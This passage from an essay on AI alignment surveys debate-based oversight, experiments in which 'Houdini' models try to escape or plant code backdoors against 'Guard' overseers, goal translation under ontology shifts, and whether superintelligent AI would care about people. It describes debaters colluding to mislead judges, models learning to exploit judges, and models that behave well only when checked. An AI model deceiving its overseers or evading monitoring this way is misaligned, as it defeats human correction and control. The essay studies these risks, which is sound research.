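meaning that she can say something to which Bob has no good reply. Longer debates add more turns to the formula. Irving and colleagues showed that with perfect play and enough turns, a judge with limited computing power can again reach the right answer to any question in PSPACE.

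The judge may also need to read very little. In *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026), Alice writes out every step of a computation and Bob points to one step that he says is wrong. The judge reads which step Bob chose, what Alice wrote there and the two values that went into it. For a computation of s steps, this takes

log₂(s) + 3

bits. A computation of a billion steps would need about 33 bits, less than the five letters of a short word take up in a text file.

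All of this depends on Bob being able to find the error and wanting to point it out. If he is a copy of Alice and they would both do better with a deceived judge, the judge will learn nothing from his 33 bits. Irving and colleagues base their proposal on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, and they say experiments are needed to find out whether this is true in any given setting.

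Debate can fail when Alice breaks a false claim into a hundred smaller claims that are each very hard to check, so that Bob knows one of them must be false but can't tell which. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem, and it arose unplanned in earlier debate experiments. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules so that Bob only has to say how likely each smaller claim is to be true. Alice must then pick one of his estimates and say whether it is too high or too low. If neither of them can find the flaw, she can't reliably beat his estimates, so Bob wins.

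The new rules also reject some arguments that are correct. If a conclusion needs a hundred independent steps to hold and each is 99 per cent likely, the chance that they all hold is about 37 per cent, but at 98 per cent each it is about 13 per cent. An honest Alice can lose with an argument this sensitive to small changes, because the judge can't distinguish it from a dishonest one. People would be safer, but they would have to do without some true and possibly valuable results. (An early version of the paper's main theorem was wrong because of how it defined this sensitivity. Three of the authors found the mistake and corrected it.)

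As the dog comparison suggests, the judge may also lack the concepts the debaters are using. Irving and colleagues imagine a dispute over one lemma in a proof thousands of pages long, in a field the judge has never studied. The judge may not know what a functor is, but can still check whether a sentence about functors follows from three others, because that depends only on the form of the sentences. They expect readers to find this unsettling. They also admit that much good reasoning uses concepts in ways nobody can reduce to rules, and that debates about questions that need such reasoning would be challenging.

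### How judges have done so far

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent test of debate with human judges, based on 507 judgments. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite statements about unfamiliar topics in science and technology, such as mirror life. The researchers arranged for about half of the judges to start with a false belief about the general topic. Judges chose the true statement 41.3 per cent of the time before reading a debate and 57.6 per cent of the time afterwards. When a single AI argued for one statement and the judge could question it, accuracy didn't improve.

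That is a real gain, but random guessing between two statements would be right half the time. When the researchers weighted the votes of groups of judges, accuracy rose from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from about 85 to 90 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85 to 79 per cent, though that drop may have been chance.

These judges had the concepts to understand the claims, such as whether supersonic airliners once carried passengers, but lacked the knowledge to assess them. The debaters also hadn't been trained to win. Carro and colleagues mention other experiments from 2026 in which models trained through debate became better at mathematics but also learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses.

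*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) describes experiments in which a strong model answered programming and logic problems, a critic agreed or disagreed with the answer, and a weaker model judged whether it was right. The critic helped in three of five pairings of models, mainly by making the judge less likely to accept wrong answers. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge did less checking of its own when it had a critic. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern makes sense. A critic is more useful when it names an input that crashes a program, which the judge can test, than when it only gives its opinion that the program is bad.

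Weak judges may do better when the AIs cooperate. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) found that the weakest judges did 6.3 per cent better on average when two models worked through their disagreement step by step than when they debated, while stronger judges did slightly worse. But a judge who can't tell whether the models share an interest in misleading him has little reason to trust their agreement.

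### Guards and Houdinis

Many researchers hope to build a chain of oversight in which people check a weak AI, which checks a slightly stronger one, and so on up to a system far more capable than people. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to estimate how often this would work. They had language models play four games in which an overseer, the Guard, tries to stop an opponent, the Houdini, from evading oversight.

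They rated the players with the Elo system from chess. If the Guard's rating is E_G and the Houdini's is E_H, the formula is

P(Guard wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400)).

Equal players each win half the time, and a Guard rated 400 points lower wins one game in eleven. But a gain in general ability doesn't always bring an equal gain at a particular game, so each model had separate ratings as Guard and as Houdini. Engels and colleagues fitted lines to show how these ratings rose with general ability, measured by scores on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers. They used the lines to estimate how often a chain with the best number of links would succeed if the final AI were 400 points above the first overseer in general ability.

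| Game | What the Guard has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Work out which player is secretly eliminating the others | 13.5% |
| Debate | Pick the right answer after hearing both sides | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a program with a hidden malfunction | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping from a fictional company | 9.4% |

A judge who guessed in Debate would score 50 per cent, while a player acting at random in the other games almost never wins, so Debate's much higher figure is not directly comparable with the others. The estimates generally fell further as the gap grew.

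These numbers aren't forecasts for a superintelligence. The experiments used models available in early 2025, the adversaries were acting on a prompt, and in Wargames another language model decided whether the AI had escaped. Some of the detailed results are also more encouraging than the percentages. Smarter Houdinis produced more working backdoors, but these weren't any harder to spot. In Debate, more capable judges did better, while more capable debaters were no more successful at fooling them. Engels and colleagues suggest looking for forms of oversight where extra intelligence helps the overseer more than the opponent.

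Still, a chain works only if every link holds, and people would have to use it repeatedly. If oversight failed 10 per cent of the time, and a single failure meant losing control for good, the chance of having lost control would exceed one half by the seventh use. For comparison, the paper cites an American standard for nuclear reactors that requires the chance of core damage to be below 1 in 10,000 per year.

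### Predicting the result but not the moves

People can also judge some things by predicting how they will end. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, pointed out that anyone who could predict a chess champion's every move could play as well as the champion. A weaker player can't do that, but he can be very confident that he will lose. Against a stronger opponent, he is less able to predict the moves but more certain of the result. Yudkowsky named this kind of uncertainty after Vinge.

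Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares studied a harder version of this problem in their 2015 paper *Vingean Reflection*. They asked how an AI could trust a smarter successor it was designing. The AI can't predict everything the successor will do, or it wouldn't need a successor, so it has to reason from the successor's design and aims.

Suppose the successor acts only when it has proved that an action is safe. The first AI would then want to prove that whatever the successor proves is true. Martin Löb showed that a consistent system of axioms can prove "if this statement has a proof, it is true" only for statements that it can already prove, which blocks the obvious way of doing this. The first AI could still trust a successor that used weaker axioms, but then each generation would reason from weaker axioms than the last. Fallenstein and Soares described partial solutions but no complete one.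 People trust surgeons without that standard of proof, but the result suggests that greater intelligence doesn't by itself make trust easy.

The chess prediction works because everyone knows what the champion wants. In losing chess, a variant, the winner is the first player to get rid of all his pieces. A spectator who doesn't know which of the two games a superhuman program is trying to win won't understand its moves in either case, and he can't use its skill to predict whether it will keep its pieces or lose them all. Similarly, greater ability makes an AI more likely to achieve its goal, which is reassuring only to someone who knows what that goal is. A person who is 90 per cent sure that an AI has the right goal has little reason to be more than 90 per cent sure that things will go well, however capable the AI is.

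Someone who was sure of an AI's goals could hand over control to it without understanding any of its actions. But people mostly infer those goals from the AI's past behaviour, and Pachocki warns that its values may not carry over to new situations.

### Rule 30 and the weather

The physicist and software developer Stephen Wolfram has argued that much of what AI does will be unpredictable for a more basic reason. A formula can predict where a thrown ball will land without following it through the air. But Wolfram thinks many processes have no such shortcut, and the only way to find out what happens is to run them. He calls this computational irreducibility.

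His favourite example is a pattern called Rule 30. It starts with one black cell in a row of white ones, and a simple rule sets the colour of each cell in the next row from three neighbouring cells in the row above. Yet the middle column looks random, and nobody has found a much quicker way to work out its billionth cell than computing the rows before it.

Wolfram infers that nobody could guarantee a powerful AI will never do anything unexpected. He is fairly calm about this because people already live with nature, which they can't predict or fully understand. He expects a world full of AI activity to feel much the same, with people using the parts that suit them.

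Some facts about an irreducible process can still be predicted, though. In Rule 30, the pattern can't spread by more than one cell on each side per row, so we know that cell 2,000 will still be white in row 1,000. Engineers who want to limit an AI need facts of this kind, such as that a program without the password can't move the money. They don't need to predict everything the program will do.

The comparison with nature is less comforting than Wolfram makes it sound. For most of history, people lost something like half of their children, and they did better later largely because they came to understand germs and crops. An AI trying to get past a safeguard would also look for its weakest part, whereas a flood doesn't seek out the weakest part of a sea wall. And people had thousands of years to learn when to plant because the seasons change slowly, but companies release new AI models every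 few months.

### Which parts somebody has to understand

Managers approve bridges and aircraft without following every calculation, so requiring complete understanding would stop nearly all engineering. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, try to say how much understanding is enough. They worry that a safety document is no longer evidence that somebody understood the system, because an AI can now produce a convincing one that no person has thought through.

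Under one proposal, whoever approves an AI system would state which parts of the safety argument she could explain and defend herself, which parts she accepts on trust, and why she trusts them. She would also list what she doesn't fully understand, noting how well she grasps each item and whether her decision depends on grasping it. For example, a manager who doesn't know how a crash test simulates a human neck may need only the result. If her decision depends on something she doesn't grasp, she would have to learn it, find good grounds for relying on someone else, or not decide. To test whether she understands the safety argument, others might ask her to defend it without help from an AI, or show her a plausible but flawed argument that a machine wrote.

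This seems a better standard than understanding everything or trusting whatever has worked so far. Its weak point is the second judgment, because someone who doesn't understand a component may be wrong about whether her decision depends on it, and she can't list gaps she doesn't know about. Barrett and colleagues applied the method to a fictional robot company that wants an AI to write its code, but they haven't yet given the tests to real decision-makers.

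People can rely on someone else's understanding only if somebody has it. Park compares mathematicians to engineers who stay on at an automated water treatment plant because they understand the chemistry and are needed when the automation fails. He worries that an AI could be right so often that institutions come to depend on it, and that by the time it is wrong, nobody will be able to work out why. A record of past success is evidence, but it is weakest for the rare, large decisions that matter most, because there are few earlier cases like them.

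### Where checking fails

Every method so far needs something that a judge can eventually call right or wrong, and some plans never produce it. If an AI proposes a new way to run a country's schools, people can check its arithmetic and its claims about what happened elsewhere, and a rival AI can help them find mistakes. But parents disagree about what schools are for, so there is no agreed test for whether the plan worked. People would find it hard to correct an AI they couldn't follow here, even if every factual claim it made passed inspection.

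Other plans have a clear test that comes too late. From the 1940s, doctors gave many pregnant women a synthetic hormone called DES to try to prevent miscarriages. In 1971, researchers linked it to a rare cancer in some of their daughters, who were by then teenagers and young women. The result was easy to understand, but doctors had already been prescribing the drug for three decades. An AI that acts much faster than people do could do a great deal before anyone noticed such a slow effect. People can wait for the evidence if they can try a plan on a small scale and reverse it. Otherwise they have to judge the plan in advance, which requires either understanding it or having good grounds for trusting the AI's goal.

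Tests can also leave out something important because nobody has thought of it. When chemists introduced CFCs for refrigerators around 1930, they checked whether the gases were poisonous or would burn, and the gases did well on both tests. Chemists did not realise until 1974 that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer.

A critic who knew about ozone could have warned the chemists developing CFCs in 1930, and they would have understood. With a superintelligence, it might be harder to explain what the tests leave out. People would write tests in their own terms, asking whether a plan harms anyone or leaves them free to choose, but the AI might describe the plan in categories that don't match "harm", "choice" or even "person". Someone would then have to decide what those words refer to in the AI's description, and a plan could pass every test because of a bad translation. Any instruction people give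 such an AI about themselves has the same problem.

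## What happens to a goal about humans when an AI's picture of the world changes

In the 1770s, most chemists thought that burning things gave off a substance called phlogiston, and that air full of it put out candles and suffocated animals. Suppose a mine owner wanted to keep phlogiston out of his tunnels. Antoine Lavoisier then showed that burning takes oxygen out of the air, and chemists stopped believing in phlogiston. Taken literally, the owner's goal no longer required him to do anything, since his tunnels had never contained phlogiston. But he would almost certainly have kept ventilating the mine and decided that he had wanted oxygen in the tunnels all along.

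An AI could have similar trouble with a goal about people. According to step 4 of the argument, the AI's worldview has no place for humans that gives them weight. This could come true even if the AI starts with a goal about people. The goal refers to things in the AI's worldview, which the AI might replace with a more accurate one, a change known as an ontology shift. The AI would then have to carry the goal over to its new categories, as the mine owner did, or the goal would refer to nothing.

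In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011), Peter de Blanc calls this situation an ontological crisis. In his example, an agent's goal is to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, and its programmers have defined temperature by the movement of atoms. The agent then adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are neither fundamental nor clearly defined, so its new model might not include them. The agent can't plan how to achieve its goal until it has translated the goal into the terms of the new model.

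Programmers could avoid the crisis by stating the goal in terms of the agent's sensor readings, because the set of possible readings stays the same whatever the agent believes. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory. Someone who wants a warm room, for example, cares about the room's actual temperature, and an agent that cares only about the thermometer's reading might tamper with the thermometer.

### A corridor with a fifth square

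De Blanc's solution is to translate the goal automatically. He considers simple models of the world with a limited number of hidden states. At each step, the agent acts, the world moves to a new state with probabilities that depend on the old state and the action, and the agent makes an observation that depends on the new state.

The agent has an old model and a new one, and its goal gives a value U to each state of the old model. De Blanc looks for a map, φ, that matches each new state with one or more old states, in proportions that add up to 1. A new state s then gets the value

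U_new(s) = Σ φ(t | s) × U(t), summed over all old states t.

To choose the map, he requires each model to be able to stand in for the other as well as possible. The agent should be able to take a state in the new model, translate it into the old one, predict the result of an action there, translate the result back, and get roughly what the new model predicts directly. The same should work in the other direction, and the two models should lead the agent to expect the same observations. So he also uses a map from old states to new ones, φ⁻¹, and picks the pair of maps that minimises

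Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹).

Here 0 marks the old model and 1 the new one. Tˣ is the table of probabilities for moving between states after action x, and A is the table of probabilities for observations. D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how badly one set of probabilities approximates another, and is zero if they are identical. (This follows de Blanc's description in words. The formula he prints has an extra map in each of the two observation terms, which makes the tables the wrong size to compare.)

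De Blanc tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can move left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then learns that the corridor has five squares. De Blanc's program started from random maps and improved them step by step. The best map from ten runs matched each end of the new corridor with the same end of the old one, and split the new middle square about equally between the old corridor's two inner squares. The right-hand end kept its value of 1 and every other square got 0, which is what most people would expect.

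The example is easy because the agent can see when it is at the right-hand end, so any good map has to match that square correctly. If the agent had wanted to stand on the second square from the left, the same map would have given the second square a value of 1 and the middle square a value of about 0.5, even though the middle square was not part of the original goal.

De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and says it would take too much computing for large models. Nobody seems to have tested it on anything like a modern AI system, whose goals, if it has any, aren't written down as a list of states with values. The choice of map also doesn't depend on what the goal was for, which could matter a great deal if the states were about people.

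### Four ways to count as alive

Suppose, as an invented example, that an AI's old model has just two states for each person. "Person alive" is worth 1 and "person dead" is worth 0. Its new model describes bodies and brains in much finer detail, and four of the new states partly match "alive":

| New state | Match with "alive" | Value it inherits |
|---|---|---|
| Someone living an ordinary life | 0.9 | 0.9 |
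| A body on life support that will never wake | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| A computer simulation of the person | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A few of the person's cells growing in a dish | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The translation looks reasonable because ordinary life still ranks first, but it can lead the AI to choose bodies on life support because they use fewer resources. Suppose an ordinary life uses 100 units of some resource each year and a body on life support uses 20. With 1,000 units, the AI would support fifty bodies on life support, worth 30 in total, rather than ten ordinary lives, worth 9.

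Keeping the number of people fixed wouldn't solve the problem. Ordinary life is risky, so suppose each person has a 60 per cent chance of surviving the next fifty years, while a body in a well-guarded ward has a 99 per cent chance. The expected value is 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 for ordinary life and 0.6 × 0.99 = 0.594 for the ward, so the AI would put everybody on life support.

A weak AI with these values would be harmless and might run a hospital well. It couldn't build the wards or overcome people's objections, so the difference between 0.6 and the correct value would rarely affect what it did. A stronger AI can reach more states, including those where the translation is worst. One of billions of possible arrangements of matter might score 0.97 for "person alive" because of an error in the translation, and the AI would then prefer it to any actual person.

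The AI in this example models people in more detail than before, and it still has a goal that somebody could describe as keeping them alive.

### Learning that people are made of atoms

Humans have been through a large ontology shift themselves. They learned that their friends are made of cells, the cells of molecules, and the molecules of atoms, which are mostly empty space. Hardly anyone concluded from this that there were no friends to care about.

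In *Rescuing the utility function*, a page on Arbital, a website that explained technical ideas, Yudkowsky argues that when something we value turns out to consist of something else, we should by default feel the same way about what it consists of. He imagines a species that values warmth for its own sake and then discovers that heat is only moving particles. Its members could despair that the universe contains no real heat, but by Yudkowsky's rule they should conclude that heat is moving particles and that a warm bath is as warm as it ever was.

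This is a claim about what a mind should do, not a prediction. He also admits that a mind that had erased all its feelings about warmth would be perfectly consistent, since it wouldn't value heat or want to value it. So an AI could adopt better physics and drop its goal about people without making a logical mistake. Reasoning well doesn't guarantee that a superintelligence would keep the goal.

Some rescues also require a choice. If the species had valued the "heat" of chilli peppers as well as the heat of a fire, it would have to decide whether both still counted. Or it might have adopted the old theory that heat is a fluid called caloric, and decided that caloric was what made warm things good. When the theory failed, it could look for whatever most resembled caloric, perhaps electricity. Yudkowsky thinks it would do better to start again from its original liking for warmth. De Blanc's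 method can't do this, because it only matches one model with another.

Humans could go back to their old picture of the world partly because they never lost it. A doctor who knows a great deal about cells still recognises her son's face as quickly as any other mother would, and her feelings for him depend on that older way of seeing. An AI that overwrote its old categories would have nothing similar to go back to. An AI that learned from human writing might keep the concept "person" alongside whatever it learned later, since so much of that writing makes no sense without it.

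People sometimes drop a goal when they stop believing in the thing it concerns. Those who stop believing in ghosts mostly stop leaving food out for them, and don't look for the nearest thing to a ghost to feed instead. Few people would call this a moral failure. But an AI might conclude, much as many philosophers have, that free choice or the self doesn't exist either, and drop the goals that depend on it.

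A concept can also split in two. Until the middle of the 20th century, a person whose brain had permanently stopped working would soon stop breathing, and their heart would stop too. Ventilators could then keep the heart beating, and the usual meaning of "dead" didn't settle whether these patients were dead. A committee at Harvard Medical School proposed a new definition in 1968, and people still argue about it.

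*The Specification Trap* (2025) describes a similar split in a value that developers might train into an AI. They teach it to value transparency, meaning clear explanations of its reasoning. Later systems become able to invent clear explanations that have little to do with how they reached an answer. "Transparency" could now mean giving clear explanations or giving true ones, and the original training doesn't determine which, because the distinction didn't exist at the time. In this case, the old worldview was accurate until AI systems changed the world, which a superintelligence could presumably do much faster.

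### Happy ghosts and real trees

De Blanc's agent has to translate its own old goal, whereas an AI that tries to do what people want has to translate their goals from their worldviews into its own from the beginning. The researcher John Wentworth calls this the pointers problem. *The Pointers Problem* describes human values as a function of latent variables, which people infer and don't observe directly. For example, a woman can't directly observe her sister's happiness, but she wants her sister to be happy and not merely to look happy.

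An AI can't simply aim for results that people would approve of if they saw them. Suppose it asks people to rank several possible worlds based on pictures. One world contains a quiet genocide that most people don't notice, but a few see photographs of mass graves in the news and rank that world low. The AI might learn that people dislike seeing mass graves in the news, and then make sure that nobody reports the killings.

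Asking people to rank the AI's actions doesn't help much if the actions don't fit their picture of the world. *The Pointers Problem* gives the example of a premodern person judging a plan that involves genetic engineering. The AI can't simply adopt the human worldview, because it would then predict badly. But if it uses its own, the things people care about may not appear in it. For example, somebody who values the happiness of ghosts wants real ghosts to be happy, and an AI that knows there are none has no obvious way to help.

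Some concepts, unlike "ghost", could survive a large change in worldview. A mind with a very different worldview could still notice that trees form a repeating pattern, and that it could learn something about other trees by studying one. It would find the pattern useful whether or not it cared about trees.

A commenter on the essay objects that nobody should impose a general method of translation from outside. People have often had to revise their ideas about what exists, and they have views about good and bad ways of doing it, so the AI could learn which ways they would endorse on reflection. This seems right but incomplete. It would rule out the life-support wards if the AI applied it properly, but "endorse on reflection" is also a human concept, so the AI would have to translate that correctly first.

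### Concepts that other minds would share

Wentworth's more hopeful idea is the natural abstraction hypothesis. *The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* divides it into three claims: that a short summary of any part of the world is enough to predict its effects far away, that people's everyday concepts are such summaries, and that many kinds of mind would arrive at the same ones. If all three are true, an AI's new worldview would probably still contain something close to our concept of a person.

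Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove a result about when one mind's concept must translate into another's. Two minds, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, but may explain them with different concepts. Alice's concept Λ is a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

- P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ), so for anyone who knows Λ, one part of the world gives no further information about the other.
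- Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂), so Alice could work out Λ from either part alone.

The temperature of a gas in a sealed container comes close to meeting both conditions. Alice can find the temperature by measuring either of two distant regions, and once she knows it, she can learn almost nothing about the positions of the molecules in one region from those in the other.

Wentworth and Lorell show that if Bob's concepts fully explain the connection between the two regions, the temperature can be recovered from them. Bob's explanation must contain whatever the regions have in common, including the temperature. This guarantee covers only concepts that can be recovered from each region alone, because Bob might explain the connection by remembering everything about just one region.

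The result still holds roughly when a concept meets the conditions only roughly. Suppose Carol tosses a biased coin in two batches of 1,000 and notes which side came up more often. The answer will usually be the same for both batches. Someone who thinks only in terms of the coin's exact bias could work out Carol's answer with at most 0.12 bits of uncertainty (a fair coin toss has 1 bit).

The concept "person" might meet the conditions fairly well. Wentworth and Lorell give the example of a system in which some features last and others quickly become scrambled. The lasting features are roughly a natural latent between the system's earlier and later states. People seem to be similar. A woman's face, memories and way of talking last from Monday to Thursday, while the details of what she had for lunch on Monday are mostly gone. An AI that predicts what she will be like on Thursday from what she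 was like on Monday would need something like the idea that she is the same person.

It is much less clear that "harm" or "a free choice" would qualify, and natural latents don't always exist. The proof also assumes that both minds make the same predictions about the relevant parts of the world, but a superintelligence would presumably make better ones. Even when the guarantee holds, it ensures only that Bob has the information. He still has to find out which of his concepts corresponds to Alice's word, and the proof gives him no reason to care about it.

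Nobody seems to have tested this theory directly on AI systems. The closest evidence comes from *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026), which finds that separate networks agree about near neighbours but not about distances. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) reports that networks also agree about how items connect on a larger scale, but much less about distances. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) replies that You's large-scale measure mostly repeats nearest-neighbour agreement. If distances do differ between networks, two AIs could agree that a body on life support is nearer to "alive" than cells in a dish are, but disagree about how much nearer, which is what decided everyone's fate in the invented example.

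*An Ontology of Representations* argues that current systems are converging on the human-scale world as human instruments and theories describe it, rather than on the natural divisions of reality. An AI that built its own instruments could drift away from that description.

An AI's concepts might also match ours only in ordinary cases. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, an essay from May 2026, compares shared concepts to the similar shapes of sharks and dolphins. Both needed to swim fast, but their shape also depended on having backbones, and octopuses evolved a different one. Image classifiers, which label pictures, agree with people about ordinary photographs of apples. But if someone adjusts a picture until the classifier gives it the highest possible score for "apple", the result no longer looks like the apple a person would imagine. The essay raises the concern that an AI's idea of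 "good" could likewise match ours in ordinary cases but differ once a powerful AI started to optimise for it.

That worry fits the invented example well, but the essay also has some encouraging evidence. Fort and colleagues trained classifiers to give consistent answers for the same picture at several resolutions. These classifiers were much harder to fool, and the changes that did fool them made sense to people. For instance, the changes that turned a cloud into a mountain added a dark outline and used the white of the cloud as snow. So developers can sometimes bring an AI's concept closer to the human one, at least for things people can see. They can check the result by looking at the picture, but they have no equally quick way to check an AI's concept of "good".

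### Instructions from ants

An AI might translate every human concept correctly and still have options that those concepts don't fit. Nobody can give a direct example of an option that people couldn't conceive of, so in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, asks what would have happened if ants had been able to make humans serve them.

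He assumes that the humans really do follow the ants' instructions, and he doesn't ask how the ants managed this. The humans succeed if they do what the ants would want by the ants' own concepts, not what humans think is good for ants. The ants' minds stay as they are, since he is not considering people who merge with machines. He also sets aside whether keeping the humans in service is fair to them. He then writes short memoirs in the voices of humans whom the ants have instructed in different ways.

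In one memoir, the humans get strong satisfaction from killing anteaters, so they breed anteaters on farms that cover much of the land, release them next to the ant colonies and spear them. Sometimes an anteater eats a lot of ants first, which makes the humans genuinely sad, but the arrangement gives them the most satisfaction on average. People who worry about AI have described many goals that go wrong like this. Conitzer adds that the ants couldn't have foreseen the farms and couldn't understand them even afterwards.

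The ants could try to prevent this by allowing only actions they would recognise. In another memoir, the humans have studied disease and identified a deadly fungus. They lead infected ants away from the colony and keep the others from following. But they aren't allowed to develop an antifungal drug, because ants couldn't understand it, so many colonies die.

In the last memoir, humans follow a more flexible instruction to do what the ants would want if they understood what humans understand. The humans set up a Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences. After much disagreement, it decides that some ants would like to travel at close to the speed of light, so that time would pass more slowly for them and they could watch other colonies develop. Conitzer doubts that the Council's question even makes sense, because an ant that could understand relativity would have to be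 very different from an actual ant.

These stories count against the view that a good instruction is enough, but they give little support to step 4. Ants are at the centre of the humans' worldview in every memoir. The fungus would have killed the colonies even if there had been no humans, so under the second instruction the humans miss a chance to help but don't make things worse. Only the anteater farms leave the ants worse off than they would have been without humans.

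People, unlike ants, can also tell an AI to explain its options, try them on a small scale first, and avoid anything it can't undo. Conitzer includes a memoir in which the humans may only give the ants information, and the ants can't understand what a disease is. But ants, like dogs, have no language we could teach them in, so their failure to learn is weak evidence about people.

Conitzer suspects that many researchers who try to make AI do what people want are thinking of something less extreme than the ants' situation, and he describes several possibilities. AI might end up only somewhat beyond people, who could still contribute to decisions with a lot of effort and help. He doubts this, partly because people still lack a good intuitive grasp of quantum physics after a century. He finds it more realistic that an AI would be vastly better than people at a few things, such as engineering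 a deadly organism, and worse at others. An AI might also imitate people well without much understanding, and be dangerous because of its speed and scale. Or it might not be superintelligent itself but be able to build something that was.

In these four cases, people could probably still say what they wanted in terms that fitted the AI's options. The fifth case is different because the AI might far exceed people intellectually but have no access to what it is like to be a person. It could know everything about the nerves involved in pain and still not know what is bad about being in pain. Its picture of people would be very detailed but might leave out what mattered most to them.

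### People in a better model of Earth

A more accurate model of Earth would still include people, because much of what happens here can't be predicted without them. At half-time in a big football match, electricity use in Britain jumps because millions of viewers put the kettle on. A model that described every power station but left out the viewers would fail to predict the jump. A model without people would also fail to predict next year's harvest or where the next road will be built.

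*Math for AI safety* (2026) gives a theorem that makes part of this precise. Testers put an agent through many altered versions of its environment, changing one variable or hiding some of what it normally sees, and tell it each time what they have changed. The agent's regret is how far its choices fall short of the best possible ones. If its regret is never more than δ, then in almost all cases that meet certain conditions, its choices reveal an approximate causal model of the environment, with an error of at most γ(δ), which is zero for a perfect agent. For example, an AI might choose between two treatments while testers vary how common an illness is. The point at which it switches treatments gives some information about how well it thinks each one works.

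The theorem implies that an AI that reliably protected people under many different conditions would have to know a good deal about what harms them. But it covers only the parts of the environment that affect the agent's utility. If an AI's goal had stopped referring to people, the theorem would imply that the AI modelled them only so far as they affected whatever the goal now referred to. For example, an AI that wanted electricity would still know about people's use of electric kettles.

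The link between the AI's model of people and its values is therefore much easier to lose than the model itself. Losing that link wouldn't turn the AI against people. If its only goal no longer referred to anything, the AI would have no reason to act. But if it also had a goal about electricity, that goal would survive the change in its picture of the world, and the AI would act on it.

An AI that cared about people and saw a shift coming would also have a good reason to prevent a bad translation of its goal, which would be a disaster by its current goal's standards. It could keep its old categories for deciding what to value and use the new ones to make predictions. Engineers do something similar when they design bridges with Newton's physics, knowing that it isn't quite true. This protection would be weaker if developers changed the AI's concepts through further training, because the AI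 might be unable to influence how its goal carried over. It also wouldn't help people if the goal had been slightly wrong from the beginning, since the AI would preserve the mistake.

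## Whether an AI far beyond us would care about us

An AI could be indifferent to people without any change in its worldview, because it might understand them very well and never have cared about them. Writers who expect this indifference often point to the gap in intelligence, since people give little thought to many creatures less intelligent than they are. But the size of that gap explains little of why people treat some animals so differently from others.

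### Dogs, horses, ants and gorillas

Americans keep roughly 90 million dogs. Owners pay for their dogs' food and operations out of affection, even though dogs don't understand what money is.

Affection doesn't always lead to good treatment. People who adore French bulldogs have bred them with faces so flat that many struggle to breathe, and American shelters kill several hundred thousand unwanted dogs a year.

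People kept working horses because they were useful. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules in 1915 and about 3 million in 1960. Over that period, the number of tractors on American farms rose from about 25,000 to more than 4 million, while horses stayed as intelligent as before. Farmers stopped breeding horses they didn't need and sold many for slaughter. Some of the meat became dog food, though few people would say that dogs are much closer to us in intelligence than horses are. Horse numbers later recovered somewhat because people liked riding them.

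People mostly have nothing to do with ants, which number about 20 quadrillion by a 2022 estimate from Patrick Schultheiss and colleagues. Gorillas are far more intelligent than ants but far worse off, because they need forests that people want for farms and charcoal. But surveys of mountain gorillas in the Virunga mountains of central Africa found about 250 in 1981 and 604 in 2015 and 2016, after decades in which rangers guarded them and tourists paid to see them. Most people did nothing for gorillas, but the few who cared had enough money and influence to protect some of the forest.

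How people treat an animal depends mostly on whether they like it, need it, meet it or want its land. An AI might relate to us in any of these ways, so we can't tell from the comparison with animals which to expect.

Over thousands of years, people bred dogs to be friendly and lovable, so the more intelligent side shaped the less intelligent one. With AI, the less intelligent side does the shaping, because companies train their models and keep the ones whose behaviour they like. That gives people an advantage, but companies can select only for what they can see, so they could end up with a model that behaves kindly when somebody is checking but not necessarily otherwise.

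### Frogs are interested in frogs

Schmidhuber expects advanced AIs to take little interest in us, and he finds this reassuring. In BCG's *Looking into the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, an interview, he argues that beings are mostly interested in others like themselves, because those are the ones they can collaborate or compete with. Politicians are interested in politicians, and frogs in frogs. Superintelligent AIs would therefore be interested mainly in one another. He adds that people don't kill ants just for being less smart, and that all the ants on Earth still weigh about as much as all the humans. (Schultheiss and colleagues put the ants at about a fifth of the human total, measured in carbon, which is still a lot of ants.)

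This argument accepts that AIs would give us no weight and denies only that they would harm us. It works if we would be like the ants in a remote forest, but not if we would be like the gorillas. AIs could also be interested in us without being similar to us, as herons are very interested in frogs because they eat them.

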